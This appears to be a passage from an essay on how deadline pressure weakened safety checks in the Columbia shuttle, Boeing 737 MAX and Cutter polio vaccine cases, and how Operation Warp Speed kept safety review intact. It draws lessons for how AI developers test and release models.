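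On 7 October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis and left a dent three inches deep in part of a booster. The foam came from the bipod ramp, a wedge where the shuttle was attached to the tank. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly", as the agency had done with every earlier bipod loss it knew about, but managers refused. They gave the fuel-tank team until 5 December to explain the loss, although the next flight was due on 10 November, and then moved the deadline until after the following flight, which was Columbia's.

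The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called it unprecedented to schedule two missions before the explanation for the foam loss was due. It judged that the Node 2 date "appears to have influenced" the managers. They also had another reason to keep flying, since a delay would have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit. The board also thought that years of harmless foam losses had taught managers not to worry. This is again Vaughan's explanation, and she wrote much of the board's chapter on the subject.

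The safety numbers were wrong as well. NASA's safety office told the readiness review that there was a 99% chance of no foam loss from the same area. The board counted seven known losses from the left ramp, and its figures show that cameras had photographed the ramp on 73 of 113 missions. That is a rate of about 9.6%, nearly ten times what the safety office had estimated. The chance of at least one loss in two flights was therefore

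1 − (1 − 0.096)² ≈ 18%,

compared with about 2% on the safety office's figure. Most losses did no serious harm, but on 16 January 2003 foam struck Columbia's wing. Managers declined to request photographs of the damage from orbit. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew.

People at NASA disagreed about whether they had been under schedule pressure. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) reports that Harold Gehman, chairman of the Columbia accident board, said every manager denied it, while workers said there was a lot. The World Socialist Web Site (2003) quotes the board's finding that managers "brushed aside" doubts about meeting the Node 2 date. NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, had promoted the date heavily. When a reporter asked whether he felt accountable for the accident, he said "Absolutely" (SpaceRef, *Transcript of NASA Press Conference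 on the Space Shuttle Columbia*, 2003). If an investigator asks only executives whether a deadline affected an AI release, they may deny it, as NASA's managers did.

Columbia is the clearest example of a safety deadline being postponed to keep a launch date. If NASA had required an explanation of the foam loss before the next flight, managers would have had to wait for it or openly waive the requirement. An AI developer could likewise require an explanation of an anomalous test result before releasing a model. However, a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off when it discovers a fault, whereas NASA could not undo a launch. The company loses that advantage if it has published the weights or if the model has already done the damage.

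### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its main short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a longstanding Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Within weeks Boeing's board had approved putting new engines on the 737, a 1960s design, which was cheaper and faster than developing a new aircraft.

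The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could make it force the nose down repeatedly. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise this and respond within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

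Boeing also assumed that regulators would let pilots of older 737s switch to the new model without training in a simulator. Avoiding this training was an important selling point, and the company had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed it. Boeing therefore had a reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and two Boeing pilots misled the agency about the range of conditions in which MCAS operated. The FAA did not require simulator training.

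A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that the fault behind the crash could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not fixed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157.

The House committee named pressure to compete with Airbus as a major cause. Others have put more emphasis on the pilots' role. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The fault was therefore survivable, but Boeing should not have relied on a third pilot being there. Competition is also an incomplete explanation, because Airbus faced the same pressure and its new jet had no comparable crashes.

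More testing time would probably not have helped, since Boeing had the test pilot's result six years before the first crash. The case is better evidence about assumptions than about compressed schedules. AI developers also count on people to respond correctly in an emergency. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let its cyber tests continue after a genuine warning. A developer could time such responses in drills, without telling staff what to expect.

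The regulatory part of the Boeing case is harder to apply to AI. An airliner cannot carry passengers without a regulator's approval, so Boeing's plan depended on what it told the FAA. American AI developers need no such approval to release a model, so they have less reason to mislead a regulator about a fault. But nobody with the power to take the model out of service is required to look for faults.

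### The Cutter polio vaccine

On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a field trial of 1.8 million children. A government advisory committee met that afternoon for about two and a half hours, and the health secretary signed the manufacturers' licences the same day. Parents were eager for the vaccine before summer, when polio spread fastest.

Manufacturers made Salk's polio vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. Salk believed the amount of live virus fell by a constant factor in each period of treatment, so a manufacturer could measure the early decline and calculate how long to continue until practically none remained. But clumps of material could shield some of the virus from the formaldehyde, allowing it to survive longer than calculated.

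An invented example shows why a forecast based on the first few days could be badly wrong. Suppose each dose starts with 10 million live particles and the number falls tenfold every 12 hours. After six days, one live particle would remain in every 100,000 doses. Now suppose one particle in a million is inside a clump, and the number of clumped particles takes ten times as long to fall tenfold. Each dose would start with ten clumped particles and still contain about 0.6 on average after six days. The early measurements would look almost identical in both cases.

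The government had a more direct warning in 1954, when Bernice Eddy, a scientist in its vaccine laboratory, found that samples from the manufacturer Cutter Laboratories paralysed monkeys. Her finding did not reach the licensing committee. Testing rules had also loosened since the trial. The manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government had all tested the trial's vaccine, but after licensing the government relied mainly on the manufacturers' own results.

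Some of Cutter's batches contained live virus. Paul Offit, a paediatrician who wrote a history of the incident, estimates that these batches gave about 40,000 children a mild form of polio. The batches also permanently paralysed 51 children and killed five. The virus then spread to families and neighbours, paralysing another 113 people and killing five more. Cutter withdrew its vaccine on 27 April, and the government suspended all polio vaccination on 7 May.

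Vaccination restarted within weeks under stricter rules, including better filtering to remove clumps and more sensitive tests on larger samples. The government also turned its small vaccine laboratory into a separate division with far more staff. These changes made the process safer without adding years, which suggests inadequate testing and staffing had been a bigger problem than how quickly the vaccine was licensed.

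The quick decision mattered mainly because it gave nobody a chance to ask about Eddy's monkey tests. Even a long review of the paperwork could have missed the fault, because Cutter's own tests had not found it. A slower process would also have left children unprotected for longer. Polio cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957, when vaccination was widespread. The same hurried process licensed many batches that protected children without harming them.

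The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer that assumes a safeguard will keep working at scale because it worked in a trial, or that licenses itself based on its own test results. The comparison is seriously limited, however, because scientists in 1955 knew they were looking for live poliovirus and could build a better test for it, while AI evaluators often have no agreed sign of danger to measure. Stricter rules therefore might not fix a faulty AI review within weeks.

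### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, shows that a schedule can be made much shorter without shortening the safety review. New vaccines had usually taken years. The programme began in May 2020, and the first vaccine it supported received emergency authorisation on 11 December, 137 days after that vaccine's final trial started.

Most of the time saved came from doing work in parallel. A company normally waits for good trial results before paying for large-scale production, because most of that money is lost if the vaccine fails. The government removed much of this risk by paying for production or ordering doses in advance, so manufacturing went ahead during the trials. Companies also overlapped the early stages of testing. If a trial and production each take six months, running them together saves six months without shortening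 either.

The final trials remained large, with about 30,000 people in Moderna's and 44,000 in Pfizer's, and independent boards monitored their safety. The FDA required a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. The FDA's outside advisers still discussed each vaccine in public before authorisation. However, the programme did not wait to see how long protection lasted, and companies continued to study this after people began receiving the vaccines.

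White House officials resisted the two-month rule in the autumn of 2020 because it made authorisation before the November election almost impossible, but the FDA published it anyway. The programme had aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021, but manufacturers had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. The delivery date slipped while the safety requirement stayed in place, the opposite of what happened with Columbia.

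The programme also had fallbacks. It supported six vaccines based on three technologies. When AstraZeneca's American trial stopped for more than six weeks to investigate a participant's illness, the other trials continued. If each of six vaccines had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be

1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 95%.

The six vaccines' chances of success were not actually independent, because all six targeted the same part of the virus. But no single failure could have stopped the programme.

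Even a full-length trial misses rare harm. About 20,000 people received Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in its trial. If a side effect never appears in a group that size, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one person in 6,700. Monitoring after release found that the vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in a few people per million, a rate too low for any practical trial to detect, and American officials paused its use for ten days in April 2021.

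An AI developer could copy much of this. It could build safeguards while testing continues, book a second outside laboratory, and pay for extra evaluators before it knows whether it will need them. If a government promised to buy from several developers once they had met a safety standard, finishing first would also be worth less.

A vaccine dose made before the trial ends sits harmlessly in a freezer, and the company throws it away if the trial fails. But an AI model can do harm before it is released, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Doing AI work in parallel therefore saves time safely only if the developer can contain the model during testing.

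### The cases side by side

| Case | Assumption | Warning at the time | Decision | Strongest reason against applying it to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German war plan, 1914 | Russia would mobilise slowly | Russia was building railways with French loans | Attack France through Belgium, with no current plan for an eastern deployment | Developers can stop and restart far more easily than armies could |
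| Missile gap, 1957–61 | The Soviet Union was building hundreds of ICBMs | The earlier bomber mistake; Army and Navy doubts | Build ICBMs quickly, and continue after the error came to light | Coming first in AGI may matter far more than having more missiles |
| Challenger, 1986 | The seals would hold in the cold, as they had on earlier flights | Engineers advised against launching below 53°F | Launch at well below that temperature | AI testers often have no specific fault to point to |
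| Columbia, 2003 | Foam loss was not a danger to the shuttle | Foam had dented a booster three months earlier | Fly two missions before explaining the loss | A company can switch off a model it hosts |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2011–19 | Pilots would respond in seconds; regulators would not require simulator training | A test pilot took more than ten seconds | Rely on one sensor and leave MCAS out of the manual | AI models in the United States need no regulator's approval before release |
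| Cutter vaccine, 1955 | Formaldehyde would kill the virus at a predictable rate | Samples paralysed monkeys | License the vaccine within hours of the trial results | Scientists knew what they were testing for |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | At least one of six vaccines would work | Vaccine development often fails | Manufacture during full-size trials and keep the two-month follow-up | Unused doses are harmless, but an unreleased model may not be |
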